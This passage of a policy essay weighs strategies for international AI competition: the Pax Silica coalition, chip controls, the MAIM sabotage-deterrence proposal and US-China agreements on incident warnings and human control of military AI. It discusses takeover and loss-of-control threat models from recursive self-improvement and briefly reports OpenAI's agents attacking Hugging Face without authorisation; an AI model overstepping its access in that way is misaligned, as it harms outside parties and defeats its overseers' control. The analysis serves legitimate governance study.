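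The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology under international safeguards. That precedent is also a warning, because India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Sharing AI could be somewhat safer if the coalition kept the chips and the model on its own territory and let other countries use the model over the internet, since it could withdraw that access. But its partners would then depend on its goodwill, which many would dislike.

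### The coalition that exists

The nearest thing to such a coalition is Pax Silica, a supply-chain partnership that the United States launched in late 2025. The governments that endorse the *Pax Silica Declaration* say they support cooperation on everything from minerals and energy to chips and frontier models. They don't name China in it, but they object to overcapacity, dumping and "excessive dependencies", all familiar Western complaints about Chinese trade. They also say they will try both to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology and to protect sensitive technology from undue access.

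Washington has since tried to make the partnership larger and more practical. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) covered a first set of new initiatives in June. *Secure Foundations* (Tulsa Today, 2026) reports that the United States signed a further declaration in San Francisco on 15 November 2026 with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The ten governments proposed five working groups, on subjects such as pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, and AI security and resilience.

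This differs considerably from what Amodei and O'Keefe had in mind. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies, so shared democratic government is evidently not a condition of entry. The members have agreed to protect technology and, more loosely, to share it, but the original declaration contains no commitment to regulate frontier developers at home, which is the first part of O'Keefe's bargain. The San Francisco list also omits two places that any policy of denial needs: Taiwan, with its chip factories, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only company that makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

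Denying technology to a rival can also hurt allies. Under American pressure, the Dutch company ASML already cannot sell its most advanced machines to China. An ASML vice-president, told that his company was a chokepoint, said he did not want to be choked. Programmable Mutter's *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* describes the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would stop ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron from selling older types as well. China could retaliate by withholding rare earths, and the Netherlands and Japan would suffer some of the harm from a policy they had not chosen.

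Partners that join for the investment also face opposition. *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) describes a planned 4,000-acre industrial centre in the Philippines, which critics fear will damage the environment and displace farming and fishing communities. In November the country's Board of Investments still expected the government to sign before the end of the year.

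### Turning a lead into influence

Both strategies treat a technological lead as a means to another end. Advocates of selling want the lead to produce lasting influence. This is most plausible for chips and cloud services, because customers continue to need the supplier, and less plausible for models that anyone can download. American Global Strategies acknowledges that such models from China are gaining ground abroad because of their cost and accessibility. Neither Beijing nor Washington can take back a model once a ministry has downloaded it.

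A government also loses some of this influence when it uses it. The United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026, which showed other governments that an American stack can stop working for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. The sensible response is to keep a second supplier. A promise never to cut anyone off would reassure buyers, but it would give up much of the leverage that was a reason to sell.

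Selling to China itself is the hardest to defend on these grounds. The Jakarta bank may stay with its supplier for years because nobody is ordering it to leave, but the Chinese government wants its companies to use domestic chips and can accept the cost of switching for strategic reasons. American Global Strategies expects China to have an exportable stack within a few years anyway, so sales would give the United States influence over Chinese developers for a short period, while giving those developers more computing power. The firm's best reply is that China would develop that stack sooner if the United States refused to sell. This may be true, but it supports selling as a way to delay Chinese independence, which is a smaller benefit than lasting influence.

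### Whether a leader spends its lead

Those who want to deny chips to a rival argue that a lead gives time for safety work. The main objection is that leaders seldom slow down to use that time. A state never knows exactly how far ahead it is, so it has a reason to widen its margin before relaxing. Its companies also compete with one another, and a two-year lead over China does not give a laboratory time to slow down if its domestic rival is two months behind. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Many of its scientists had joined for fear that Germany would build the bomb first, but when Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up, he was almost alone in leaving.

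The response to Amodei's September essay was a fairly direct test of whether a government with a lead in AI would use it to slow down. Alberto observed in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies dominated the frontier and that China was too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the Western lead. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal. Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". This was one decision by one president, and the Accord that followed did adopt something like Amodei's outside evaluators. Still, a supporter of the entente could hardly have hoped for better conditions, and the US government chose not to use its lead to slow down.

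Some critics suspect that companies invoke the race to avoid restraint. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead, though it accepts that some who make such arguments are sincere. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a similar shift in Washington, where a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI in 2021 and 2022 narrowed into a concern about China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but doubts that a company that is winning the race and preparing to go public should help set its speed.

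The strategy also contains a tension. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei suggested that a temporary lead might become durable because AI systems can help make smarter AI systems. By September 2026, he considered that same process one of the main reasons to slow down. A coalition could use its two years to build more capable AI, which may make its lead permanent, or to test its AI, which may make it safe, but it can't use the same month for both. The pressure to keep building will be greatest when the rival is close.

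The best reply is that a lead only makes caution possible, and that governments should not leave the decision to the leader's goodwill. In his November essay Amodei proposed legislation with mandatory risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, as well as speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that develops its successors without human control. O'Keefe's bargain answers the objection differently, by making domestic regulation a commitment from the start instead of adding it once the coalition feels secure. Under either proposal, a government that thinks the winner takes everything still has little reason to pass such a law. But companies have said publicly that they would accept limits, and a law that covered all of them would also bind the laboratory two months behind.

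Slowing down may also shrink the American lead by less than the time lost. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that American restraint would slow China too, because the American models available to Chinese companies would be less capable. Suppose the United States is 24 months ahead and makes no progress for six months. If China's progress does not depend on American models, the lead falls to 18 months. If half of it depends on new American models, China advances only three months in that time and the lead falls to 21. The size of this effect is unknown, and it is probably smallest when the lead is longest, since a developer two years behind still has plenty of older American work to copy.

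Amodei offers his own company's record as evidence that a leader can hold back, saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not. He also argues that a company that stays ahead to raise standards leads its competitors to race as well as to copy its safety practices, and that this is a bad trade if the standards are too low.

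States may face the same problem. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it needs to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Early signs are discouraging. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, dismissed Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's development and preserve American hegemony. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* quotes Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who expects AI to take over the work he loves. He says he has no choice but to join "the cruel arms race" because other companies would continue without him, and he particularly does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. One researcher's blog post cannot represent a country, but Chinese readers received it warmly, and he reasons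 much like an American who fears a Chinese lead.

An entente would end with China giving up the competition only if Beijing preferred a share of the benefits to a chance of leading. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will not agree to any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. He therefore wants the United States to be ready to threaten tighter trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. The United States would then use chip controls to bargain as well as to stay ahead.

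## Deterring a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it

Besides withholding chips to slow a rival's AI projects, a state could threaten to sabotage them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out a national strategy based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, they sabotage its project before it succeeds. Because every state can foresee this, none should dare to try. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

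MAIM is partly a forecast that great powers will sabotage threatening AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it, and partly advice on how governments can make that sabotage more orderly and less likely to end in war. The forecast could be right even if the advice is bad, but Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that responses to the proposal have sometimes confused the two.

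### Why a threat of sabotage might restrain both sides

The argument starts from what a state would lose if only its rival had superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect that rival to develop new weapons faster than anyone could match them, and perhaps to make nuclear deterrence useless. An American promise to use the system peacefully would not reassure Russia, because nobody could enforce it afterwards.

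In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney questioned whether any state could get that far ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a small lead could grow quickly through full recursive self-improvement, which they call an "intelligence recursion". If this made research ten times faster and one state began three months before its rival, the leader would have made 30 months of progress at the old pace by the time the rival began. A recursion could also produce a system that its makers cannot control, so the rival has reason to fear the project whether it goes well or badly.

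Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt this first step. Delaney thinks that even a superintelligence might fail to disable a whole arsenal before its owner noticed, and that dozens of surviving warheads could still reach their targets. A state that trusted its arsenal to survive would have less reason to attack a data centre.

The second step is that states can disrupt such a project. Frontier training takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to hide easily underground. Most laboratories guard their secrets poorly, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but the work would take time and money away from the race.

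The last step in the argument is that vulnerability leads to restraint, because it changes the payoffs in the first section's prisoner's dilemma. In that game, a state got 5 if it went fast while its rival was careful, and 3 if both were careful. Now suppose the careful rival may sabotage the fast state's project, leaving the fast state with 1. If the chance of successful sabotage exceeds one half, going fast is worth less than 3 on average, so mutual caution becomes stable. Each state has to believe that the other can detect and sabotage its project, but doesn't have to trust the other's intentions.

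Deterrence of this kind does little against terrorists, who may have no data centre to threaten. The strategy therefore includes nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and the files of powerful models away from such groups, and building safeguards against misuse into the models. The third part, competitiveness, means using AI to strengthen the economy and armed forces and making more chips at home, so that a state stays strong without seeking a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues reject an American crash programme to reach superintelligence first, because it assumes that rivals would accept losing without trying to stop it.

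### A ladder of responses

The authors arrange possible responses on an escalation ladder, from mild to severe. It starts with spying and moves up through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on AI facilities. At the top are wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state that starts low gives its rival a chance to back down and shows that it is willing to go further.

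Some of the advice is meant to keep escalation from getting out of control. Governments should tell each other in advance which projects they would regard as threatening, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs a consumer chatbot. They should build large data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. They should also avoid fortifying AI projects so heavily that a rival sees the fortification as a bid for dominance, and they should work towards inspections that make spying less necessary.

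### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM alludes to Mutual Assured Destruction, or MAD, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Both kinds of deterrence depend on conditions that are harder to meet when the act being deterred is research.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| The rival can see the act | A nuclear attack is hard to miss | Dangerous research can look like ordinary computing |
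| Both sides know the threshold | The use of a nuclear weapon is a distinct event | Companies automate research by degrees |
| The threat is credible | Enough weapons survive an attack to answer it | Sabotage has to work before the project succeeds |
| The response stays limited | The threat succeeds if nobody ever carries it out | States may carry out small attacks, which must not grow into a war |

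Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. MAD was stable because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires each state to remain able and ready to strike first. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, describes an older proposal by Baum and colleagues that is closer to MAD. The threat is to retaliate against anyone who attacks essential AI infrastructure, so it protects the data centres that MAIM leaves exposed.

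Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems differ. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and say MAIM needs to hold only for some years, until states can set up something easier to verify. They also argue that the risk of losing the project deters states whether or not the victim can identify the saboteur. Iran is an awkward precedent, however, because it had no nuclear weapons to answer an attack with, while the United States, China and Russia all do.

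Nuclear history also gives the proposal some support. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. An earlier American plan for international control had failed because Moscow thought it would preserve American dominance. This fits Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that mutual vulnerability can lead rivals to cooperate, although the superpowers were vulnerable to retaliation, not sabotage.

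### Seeing the project and knowing the threshold

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that chips and buildings are poor guides to AI progress because a new algorithm may matter more. DeepSeek's R1 model reportedly surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025, even though they had every reason to be watching. The work may also be spread over many laboratories, and a breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can interpret it. Spying creates another problem, because a spy who can check a rival's progress can often steal it too.

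Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a good defence of MAIM as a forecast, because frightened states might attack on bad information whatever anyone advises. It is a weaker defence of MAIM as advice, because if governments come to accept sabotage as a normal response to a threatening project, a mistaken reading becomes more likely to lead to an attack.

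Hendrycks and his co-authors propose the recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation on its own, as an example of a threshold. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis objects that this threshold comes late and is hard to pinpoint. A developer that lets AI write software is already close to one that lets AI do research, so a rival would have little time to react. The developer could also hand over slightly more of the work each month, with no single step big enough to justify an attack. If Amodei is right that AI already speeds up the development of its successors, this gradual shift has begun.

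Analysts disagree about whether a rival would have time to respond to a recursion. Abecassis considers it plausible that the recursion would be over first, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it taking months or years. They add that deterrence can work without an exact line that triggers retaliation. American generals, for example, have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that limit. When Lawfare asked Hendrycks whether a single dangerous capability would trigger sabotage, he said it would depend.

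Vague limits can deter an act that is obviously drastic, such as shutting down another country's power grid, because the government responsible knows how serious the act is even if it cannot predict the response. But when a country's companies go from automating 60% of their research to 70%, its government may not realize that anything new has happened. A rival that threatens sabotage therefore has to make clear both what it would do and what it is objecting to.

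### Whether sabotage would work and stay limited

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, doubt that the threat is credible. As Mazarr restates their case, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. According to the MIRI essay, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed but never stopped them, though he admits that the sample is small. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see a place for carefully designed deterrence, but they too expect it to slow AI rather than halt it. They think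 deterrence would become unstable if missiles were the only threat left.

The RAND commentary raises a harder problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. A state that gives in to the threat loses its programme, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack. In the payoff example, being careful is then worth 1 instead of 3, the same as having one's project wrecked, so going fast is the better choice unless sabotage is certain to succeed. To restore deterrence, the rival would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project. If wider attacks would leave the fast state with −3, a chance of just over one half of that outcome would again be enough to deter it.

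The rival would have moved from deterrence by denial, which makes an act likely to fail, to deterrence by punishment, which threatens to harm the state that acts even if it succeeds. Abecassis considers punishment much more dangerous because it means attacking things other than the AI project and invites retaliation in kind. The alternative is to make restraint more attractive. A state may well prefer giving up only the recursion, and continuing to develop useful AI by safer methods, to having its project wrecked.

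Hendrycks and Khoja answer that tying the threat to especially risky methods pushes the rival towards other ones, and that a rival that continues anyway must spend heavily on protection, which slows it down. They doubt that any state expecting this response would press on no matter what. But slowing a determined rival achieves less than deterring it, and the attacks have to continue for as long as the race does.

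Nobody can be sure that acts of sabotage would stay small. The RAND commentary warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side searching the other's research for signs of danger. Arnold describes how this could escalate, because a state that expects an attack on its own project has a reason to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves worry that countries with weak AI industries, such as Russia, might choose outright war if they lost hope of disrupting or copying the leaders. They see MAIM's warnings and graduated steps as the way to prevent this. They reply to the charge that such threats are coercive by arguing that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression and that resisting it is self-defence. Few governments today treat building advanced AI as an act of war, but Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAD would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

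Delaney has estimated how likely the forecast is, taking the United States as the leader. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thinks it 60% likely that China would disrupt American AI enough to delay it by six months, and if it did, 60% likely that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance of the whole sequence. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show that the sequence can be unlikely even if each step is more likely than not.

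### A case in which the evidence is unclear

Suppose state B learns that several of state A's data centres are running at full power day and night, and that copies of a new model seem to be designing and testing other models. This may be recursive self-improvement that will give A a decisive lead within months, or it may be a company using AI to help its engineers, as B's own companies do.

B's analysts initially put the chance of a bid for dominance at 5%. They believe that such a bid would produce these signs 80% of the time and that ordinary development would produce them 20% of the time, so seeing the signs raises their estimate to about 17%. If B thinks that failing to stop a real bid would be nine times as bad as attacking a harmless project, it will prefer attacking to waiting whenever the probability of a real bid is above 10%. B would therefore attack, although the odds are nearly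 five to one that the project is harmless. The numbers are invented, but very high stakes will push any such calculation toward attack.

Hendrycks and his co-authors would advise B to escalate gradually if it suspects A. B should first tell A what worries it, ask for an explanation and for access, and collect more intelligence. If A refuses, B could carry out a limited disruption and wait for the reaction before considering going further. Hendrycks and Khoja think that if A still refused to negotiate and fortified its project, B would have ample confirmation of hostile intent. That inference is doubtful, because even a peaceful A would want better defences after B had attacked its data centres, and A is already supposed to protect its models from thieves under the nonproliferation part of the same strategy.

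Better information would help B much more than a better ladder. If inspections cut the false alarm rate from 20% to 1%, the chance of a bid would be 81% when B saw the same signs and about 1% when it didn't. B would then attack far less often and usually be right when it did. But A has to let the inspectors in. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat of sabotage gives B the leverage to demand this. Abecassis finds the reasoning circular, because B needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat and a believable threat to get inspections.

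The strategy does not specify the probability at which B should act, how long B can safely wait when a recursion might take weeks or years, or what B should do if A repairs the damage and carries on. It also leaves open what A would have to do for the sabotage to end. This last gap may be the most serious, because a threat restrains a state only if the state believes that complying will keep it safe, and A cannot tell whether B wants to prevent a recursion or only to catch up.

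### Earlier thresholds or stronger defences

Abecassis would move the threshold back to a point that B can see. States would object to the making of advanced chips, or to their concentration in data centres large enough for frontier development, before anyone could run a recursion. B would object while A was still assembling the hardware, leaving months or years to settle the matter. How well outsiders can monitor such hardware is a separate question. Either way, this version has a serious drawback, because it holds back advanced AI altogether, along with some of its benefits, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors want to stop only the most destabilising projects. Abecassis also suggests combining the threats with a credible promise to share benefits, so that A would gain something by complying.

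RAND researchers recommend nearly the opposite. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would watch China's progress closely and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would make its data centres, infrastructure and society hard to disable, partly by dispersing and concealing AI facilities. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes deterring conflict through a more resilient AI industry, without disrupting American progress. A state that can survive an attack has less reason to fear one, and its rival has less reason to try. Such resilience would also remove the mutual vulnerability that MAIM depends on, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a hidden and heavily fortified race would invite panic.

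The choice between the two approaches depends largely on how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small advances, uneven across fields, so that no single moment offers one state complete control. B could then let uncertain signs pass, because it would have time to respond. He acknowledges that a single, profound threshold would change this. If a recursion can turn a lead of three months into one of several years, strong defences around A's data centres would protect the project that B most fears, and a promise from A would do little to reassure B.

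## Limited agreements between states that go on competing

Two states can keep an agreement without trusting each other if neither would gain much by breaking it. Few agreements to slow AI would meet that condition, because each side may expect an advantage from going faster. Supporters of limited agreements expect the rivalry to continue and look for promises that do meet it, such as a promise to warn each other of accidents. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and shut down a Chinese hospital, neither government would want Beijing to mistake the accident for an attack. The two states could promise to give such warnings without slowing their work on AI or agreeing about rights or the proper role of the state.

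### What the Cold War agreements left out

The United States and the Soviet Union made several such agreements while preparing for nuclear war against each other. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum setting up a direct link, the "hotline". Each had to keep its end working at all hours and deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The link carried only text. The memorandum did not specify which events called for a message, and it did not limit weapons. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used the link to explain why American aircraft were flying towards a damaged US ship, a movement Soviet commanders might otherwise have misread.

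The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 dealt with harassment between American and Soviet warships and aircraft. In 1967 an American destroyer had collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The agreement required commanders to keep clear of the other side's formations, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at its ships, and to announce dangerous exercises in advance. Naval officers from both sides met every year to review complaints. The agreement set no minimum distance between ships, did not cover submerged submarines, and left both navies free to grow and to sail where they liked.

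The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union led to an interim agreement in 1972, which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and at sea for five years, and to a separate treaty that restricted missile defences. Each side used its own satellites to check the other's compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. But the interim agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, so both countries fitted more warheads to their existing launchers. An AI agreement that limited only computing power could have a similar result, because developers would put more effort into algorithms that achieve more with the same chips.

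Current proposals for AI cover a similar range.

| Agreement | What each side gives up | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | Some secrecy about its accidents | Channel agreed in September, triggers unclear |
| Shared terms for risk | Some secrecy about how it tests models | Dialogue under way, no published definitions |
| Human control over certain military decisions | Possibly some speed in war | A 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons and a broader, unwritten one from November 2026 |
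| Verified slowdown or halt | Progress at the frontier and secrecy about chips | Proposals from research groups |

### Warning each other about accidents

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Camp and Bachman (2025) call the results modest in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper for the American weapons laboratory Sandia. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on more practical measures at their Washington summit in September 2026. A White House fact sheet released on 25 September announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Both governments confirmed the channel and said they would also speed up work on military crisis communications,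 according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

They have not made clear when anyone should use it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that the two sides had settled neither the type of incident to report nor the content of a notice. Analysts interviewed by the American broadcaster VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. The July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold could produce more minor reports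 than the recipients can handle, while a high one could delay a warning until the damage is done. Each government would also need its own companies to report incidents to it first.

A warning helps only if the other side has some reason to believe it. Suppose an American AI agent disables part of a Chinese power grid, and Beijing initially thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington did it deliberately. Washington says it was an accident. If it would say so after 90% of accidents, but also after 60% of deliberate attacks to hide them, Beijing's estimate falls only to 22%. If the message must also include technical logs, which Washington could provide after 90% of accidents but could fake after only 10% of attacks, the estimate falls below 5%. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that the two governments should decide in advance what evidence a notice must contain.

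But if Beijing expects such logs after an accident and none arrive, its estimate rises to almost 80%. A channel that one side fails to use could therefore make a crisis worse than having no channel at all. Companies may not notice an incident for days, so the two governments would need to agree to accept early, incomplete notices.

Sharing logs is risky because they can reveal what a model can do and where its developer's defences failed. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks. A government has little reason to announce its own attack, so in such cases the channel is mainly useful for asking questions and warning the other side about a third party.

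### Agreeing on what counts as dangerous

A notice that a model has reached a "critical" level of risk is of little use if the two countries measure risk differently. If American and Chinese laboratories used comparable tests of, for example, whether a model can break into a power station's computers, each would understand what the other was reporting. This would require the countries to disclose more than a hotline does, because a good test can reveal which abilities a developer has found in its own models, and some tests contain information that would help an attacker.

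The two governments have started with the name of the technology. The White House said they had agreed to call it super intelligence. China's foreign ministry, according to 羊城派's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), said that it took the American position seriously and respected the American wording, which is not quite the same as adopting it. The difference matters little in practice, but if the two sides can give different accounts of an agreement about a word, they could easily do the same with an agreement about weapons.

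Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the talks for the United States. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides would exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences. Trump's account of the Shenzhen meeting nine days later was vaguer. 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits on super intelligence. Asked what "minimal" meant, Trump said they had not discussed definitions.

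Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University, thinks the most realistic goal for now is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Such a conversation commits neither side to anything, but it could correct mistaken beliefs. In the stag hunt described in the first section, a state should be careful only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to be careful too. If Chinese officials learned that American laboratories delay releases after failed safety tests, or American officials learned the same about Chinese laboratories, they would think their rival more likely to be careful. They could also come to think it less likely, if they learned that the other side tests very little.

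### Keeping people in military decisions

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons, which Camp and Bachman consider the most significant result of the talks up to then. Trump and Xi may have gone further at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but the evidence comes almost entirely from one side.

Bessent described the understanding on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that people should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later in the interview he said that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. A promise covering any military decision would apply to a drone choosing a target or a ship's defences shooting down a missile,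 while one covering the start of major operations might apply only to the decision to attack, after which machines could choose every target.

The Chinese account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which drew on the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. A Chinese official could cite that statement in support of Bessent's version, but it does not mention military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how the agreement would work or be monitored.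 For now it is best to treat the agreement as an American report of an oral understanding that is consistent with China's public position.

Even a written text would have to define human involvement. An officer who has twenty seconds to approve a list of targets is involved, but may do little more than press a button. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without clear limits commanders could come to depend on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error might start or prolong a conflict. Such scenarios would help negotiators decide which decisions an agreement should cover.

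Compliance with the Incidents at Sea agreement was easier to check, because a captain could see whether another ship was aiming its guns at him. Nobody outside a command centre can easily tell whether a person or a program chose a target, and a military that secretly leaves the choice to machines may react faster. A promise to leave that choice to people is therefore a poor candidate for an agreement without verification. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception, because leaders of nuclear states want to keep the launch decision for themselves whatever their rival does, so they lose little by promising not to give it to a machine.

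### Whether the talks would survive a quarrel

Limited agreements are most valuable when relations are bad, which is also when governments are most likely to suspend them. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined a call from the US defence secretary. A channel for discussing AI could fail in the same way, even if the equipment worked.

Some Chinese experts take this problem seriously. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, has proposed a minimum framework for AI that would survive rivalry between the two countries. The affiliation suggests that at least part of the Chinese state finds the idea acceptable, although it does not make the proposal government policy. Such a framework would need to be modest enough that neither side wants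 to cancel it as a punishment, and separate enough from other disputes that neither can easily use it as a bargaining chip.

The present dialogue is not very separate from the two countries' other disputes. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports China's commerce ministry as saying that the first round took place as part of their trade consultations in September. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. On 8 October, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman told a reporter who asked about the dialogue's schedule and participants to ask the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Having senior economic officials in charge gives the talks access to both leaders, but it also exposes the talks to quarrels over tariffs and chips. The Incidents at Sea agreement, by contrast, left most of the work to naval officers,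 who had a professional interest in avoiding collisions whatever their governments were arguing about.

So far the dialogue has survived such disputes. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, and China objected, but the leaders still met three days later. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug. The dialogue may soon face a harder test, because the trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027.

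The next round of the AI dialogue was set for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether it took place. The G20 summit in Miami will not meet until 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to АиФ's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The leaders will have to divide their time there between AI and two other issues they left for Miami, tariff cuts and the future of the truce.

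### Agreements to slow or stop

None of these measures would prevent either country from building superintelligence. The most demanding proposals would limit frontier development and have the parties check one another's compliance. They include the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, and a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. David Abecassis, whose criticism of MAIM appeared in the previous section, co-wrote the MIRI draft.

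In MIRI's plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts the development of more dangerous AI while people continue to use existing systems. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and allows monitored runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Training the 500-billion-parameter model from the first section would take thirty times that much compute, so the coalition would not allow anyone to train another model of that size.

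The parties would also track chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip introduced in 2022, would have to be in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed in the first section, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a small hidden cluster could not quickly train a banned model. Many small clusters working together could, which is one reason the draft requires further checks.

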